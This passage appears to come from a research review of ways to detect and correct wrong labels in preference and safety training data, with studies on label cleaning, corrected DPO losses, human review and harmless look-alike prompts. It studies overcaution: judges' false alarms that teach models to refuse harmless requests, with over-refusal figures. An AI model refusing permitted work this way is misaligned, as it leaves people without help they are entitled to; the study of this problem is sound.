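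A newer method looks for wrong labels by examining a model already trained on them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, calculated which parameters each example would change under its current label and under the most likely alternative. They flagged the example if the alternative label produced a pattern of changes more typical of its class. In 22 tests on images, retraining without the flagged examples raised accuracy by 11.5 points on average, while removing the same number of examples at random did not help.

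A trial on safety data would need the same control, because removing any reports of harm, true or false, might make a model less cautious. The method is also worse at catching mistakes between related categories, which matters for look-alike prompts. On one set of images labelled by people, it caught 28% of these mistakes, compared with 54% of those between unrelated categories.

Cleaning the labels can also fail to improve the model. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used three detectors to find wrong labels in data on 870,514 phone apps. All three flagged the same 7,598 apps, under 1% of the total. Removing suspect labels never improved the retrained model's AUROC, and reversing the labels of those 7,598 apps made almost no difference. According to the paper, correcting so few labels can hardly change an average over a large test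 set, and the test labels contained the same kinds of errors.

Both problems could affect a trial on refusals. A small cluster of false alarms might barely change the average refusal rate, even if it made a model refuse every question about stopping a program. If the judge that raised those false alarms also scored the retrained model, it would count the new, helpful answers as failures.

### Removing, reversing or setting aside

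Once software has found a suspect preference label, it can remove the pair of answers or reverse the label. Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets in *Clean First, Align Later*. They trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' answers. The table shows average scores for three of the ways to find suspect labels.

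| Who judged the label wrong | Anthropic data, removed | Anthropic data, reversed | SafeRLHF data, removed | SafeRLHF data, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.11 | 5.77 | 6.93 | 5.75 |
| Most of six reward models | 7.29 | 7.01 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| All six reward models | 6.28 | 6.84 | 3.27 | 3.20 |

Without cleaning, the scores were 6.00 on the Anthropic data and 6.32 on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset related to BeaverTails. Removal generally worked better than reversal. Yeh and Li explain that reversing a label helps only if the other answer is better, but in some pairs both answers suggest something harmful. Reversal also does damage when the original label was right.

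The majority vote did best, which seems to support adding more judges. Yeh and Li note, however, that without true labels they cannot tell how many of the removed pairs were mislabelled and how many were good. The scores are also erratic. On SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models rejected nearly halved the score, while removing every pair that most of them rejected, including those same pairs, raised it by a third. Nor do the scores measure caution, since a reward model that favours refusals would give an overcautious model a high score.

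A third option is to set a doubtful label aside without deciding what it should be. *AutoRefine* (2026) tested this on proposed code changes. The researchers reversed a quarter of the labels at random, then had Claude Opus 4.8 decide which ones to set aside.

| Material | False alarms set aside | Real failures set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Faults often visible in the code change | 13 of 24 | 16 of 73 |
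| Faults not visible in the code change | 19 of 21 | 20 of 27 |

In the first test, the precision of the failure reports rose from 75% to 84%. In the second, it rose from 56% to 78%, but only nine of the 48 reports were left. Discarding every failure report would have reduced the overall share of wrong labels just as well. The model could not separate real failures from false ones because the material it read did not show the fault. In both tests it also kept most of the failures mislabeled "pass", so its screening mainly removed reports of failure. The researchers had written this preference into their instructions.

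### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can keep every example and adjust the loss. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, did this for preference data. Let A be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair as labelled, B the loss with the label reversed, and ε the share of labels that are wrong. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)A − εB] / (1 − 2ε).

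The true loss is A when the label is right and B when it is wrong. Averaged over both cases, the true loss has a weight of [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1, and the loss for the wrong order cancels out.

The correction requires more data, by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the share of labels that are wrong. It needs about 1.6 times as much data if 10% of labels are wrong and 25 times as much if 40% are. In a test on writing positive film reviews, with 40% of labels reversed at random, ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88 and the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. The corrected version also did better than ordinary DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, with an assumed error rate of 10%.

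Developers seldom know the true rate. If they assume a rate a and the true rate is e, the average loss becomes

[(1 − a − e) × true loss + (e − a) × loss for the wrong order] / (1 − 2a).

If the developer assumes 10% of labels are wrong when 20% are, the result is the same as ordinary training with 12.5% wrong labels, so the correction removes only part of the error. If the developer assumes 20% when the true rate is 10%, the loss for the wrong order gets a negative weight. Training can then lower the average loss without limit by making the model ever more certain of its preferences.

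The formula also assumes that errors are equally common in both directions. For labels of "safe" and "harmful", suppose instead that a share q of safe examples carries the label "harmful" and that the judge misses no harmful ones. The developer can then leave the loss on reports of harm unchanged and use

(S − qH) / (1 − q)

for each example labelled safe, where S and H are the losses for the labels "safe" and "harmful". This offsets the false alarms on average without discarding any real failures.

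Correcting for label errors with a single average rate does little when the errors cluster in one topic. Suppose 60% of preference labels about stopping computer programs wrongly favour a refusal, while the average error rate across all topics is 1.7%. A correction based on the average leaves an effective error rate of 60% on that topic, so the model still learns to refuse. Any assumed rate below 50% has the same limitation, because the correction does not change which answer most of the labels favour.

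*When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate error rate for each pair. A pair with an estimated rate of 50% has no effect on training, and the method can reverse the direction of training for a pair above 50%. This could in principle correct the cluster, but only if the estimates identify it.

In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), two methods for finding individual errors caught nearly every reversed label but also flagged many correct ones, 14% to 18% in one case and 28% to 37% in the other. When the researchers tuned the paper's own method for the best results, it mostly gave suspect pairs less weight instead of reversing them, because reversing a correct label did more harm than reversing a wrong one did good.

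Random errors may not need correcting. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write programs, using a checker that made mistakes at chosen rates. When the checker rejected 5% of correct programs and accepted 5% of wrong ones, the best test score during training was 0.892. The score was 0.896 when the checker rejected half of all correct programs, and it fell to 0.781 only when the checker also accepted half of the wrong ones. Most of these figures come from single runs. They are also weak evidence about safety training, where a model can always satisfy the judge by refusing.

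### Paying people to check

Human reviewers cost more than automated judges, but they may make different mistakes. In the earlier example, 606 reports remained after a second check that shared half of the first judge's errors. If a person reads them all and independently misjudges 10% of the real failures and 10% of the false alarms, 130 real failures and 46 false alarms remain, for a precision of 74%. Another automated check would leave precision at 23%.

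*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) cites an estimate of $0.67 for a human preference label and puts the cost of GPT-4o's scores at about $0.005 per example. At $0.67 each, human review of the 606 reports would cost about $406. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models, trained annotators spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Reviewers who can tell whether a chemistry answer is dangerous would presumably charge more.

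Having people review every case becomes expensive with larger datasets, so researchers have tried sending them only the doubtful ones. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and ranked the pairs by how closely the reward model's scores matched the labels. The software reversed the labels with the strongest mismatch, and people labelled the next most doubtful pairs. The team then trained a new reward model on the improved data and repeated the process for several rounds.

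On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels 74.7% of the time. After people had labelled 6% of the pairs, the reward model matched the human labels 89.6% of the time. Each human label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair. For 100,000 pairs at the prices above, using GPT-4o's labels and having people review 6% would cost about $4,500, while labelling every pair by hand would cost $67,000.

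The team then trained a language model on each set of labels and compared its answers with those of the same model before preference training.

| Labels used in training | Answers preferred to the earlier model's |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human review | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human review | 58.1% |
| People only | 55.7% |

The human labels were essential but had little effect by themselves. Without them, five rounds of the software revising its own labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Adding human labels alone brought it to 75.8%. Accuracy rose to 87.7% when the team also left out doubtful machine labels and repeated the human ones in training.

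These figures measure agreement with people's preferences, not over-refusal, and targeted review could easily miss the false alarms that matter most. If GPT-4o consistently labels refusals as the better response to questions containing "kill", the reward model will learn that pattern and strongly agree with those labels. The ranking will then put them among the safest labels, where people check fewer than one pair in a thousand.

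A developer could guard against this by having people also read a few reports from every topic. If 60% of the reports on a topic are false, a careful reader who checks five at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one false alarm.

Targeting may also matter less in other settings. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) tested a pool of examples, some of them mislabelled, that a model could consult when making decisions. Checking a random 10% of the pool recovered 0.7 points of accuracy, while checking the 10% that the model consulted most recovered 1.0 points. The difference was too small to show that targeting helped.

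### Adding harmless look-alikes

A developer can outweigh false alarms, without having to find them, by training the model on good answers to similar requests. Zhang and colleagues built FalseReject, a dataset of about 15,000 such requests for training and 1,100 for testing, in 44 categories. One language model wrote requests that sounded harmful, and another tried to work out whether they were. The software kept a request only if at least one model refused it and a further check found it harmless. People checked only the test requests.

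The training answers distinguish the harmless reading of a request from any dangerous one, answer the harmless reading in detail, and give guidance about the dangerous one. Zhang and colleagues trained five base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. For two of these models, the table shows the share of harmless requests that received a full or safe partial answer and the share of harmful requests that the model refused or answered safely.

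| Model and training data | Harmless, OR-Bench hard | Harmless, FalseReject | Harmful, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general only | 53.3% | 65.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with look-alikes | 77.5% | 99.2% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, general only | 44.6% | 57.4% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, with look-alikes | 64.7% | 98.8% | 95.6% |

Training on FalseReject substantially reduced over-refusal without reducing safety. OR-Bench is a fairer test of this than FalseReject's own test set, whose requests came from the same process as the training requests. The training examples also teach models to give cautious partial answers, which the scoring counts as successes, so part of the gain may come from models replacing refusals with hedged answers.

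The form of the answers may matter as much as the number of harmless requests. When the general training data was worked reasoning, Llama-3-8B already gave useful answers to 98.3% of the OR-Bench requests, but it safely handled only 32.9% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. Adding 1,300 FalseReject examples with similar reasoning raised the share handled safely to 97.8%, which simply teaching the model to answer more requests would not have done.

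This method keeps all the real failures in the data, but it keeps the false alarms too. Suppose 100 of the false alarms are about stopping computer programs, and the model learns that topic separately from others. If the model refuses when at least half of the examples on a topic call for refusal, the developer needs just over 100 good answers to outweigh the false alarms. If a cautious developer sets that threshold at 10%, they need more than 900. The developer also has to know which topics need good answers, and a general set of look-alikes may contain few or none about the judge's particular mistake.

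### The methods side by side

The table adds three methods from other kinds of systems. One replays a counterexample on the real system. Another, Anthropic's overlap filtering, keeps an attack only if its answer overlaps enough with a reference answer. The third raises an agent's cost limit to allow for false alarms. The table leaves out regret, which discounts failures that no agent could avoid, because researchers have tested its effect on skill but not on caution.

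| Method | Real failures lost | Measured effect | Did overcaution fall after retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic label cleaning | 24 of 97 cleared reports | Better toxicity classifiers | Not measured |
| Vote of six reward models | Unknown | Higher average reward with majority removal | Not measured |
| Setting doubtful labels aside | 22% and 74% in two tests | Wrong labels fell from 25% to 20% and 14% | Not measured |
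| Noise-corrected loss | None discarded | Better answers despite wrong labels | Not measured |
| Targeted human review | Not reported | Better labels and preferred answers | Not measured |
| Harmless look-alikes | None discarded | 20 to 24 points more useful answers on OR-Bench for two models | Yes |
| Replay on the real system | None if the replay is exact | Identifies impossible failures | Not measured |
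| Overlap filtering | Not reported | Removed attacks that had not obtained the harmful answer | Apparently, but no separate figure |
| Raised cost limit | None discarded, but the agent may accept more real danger | Better performance in one robot task | Probably, in that task |
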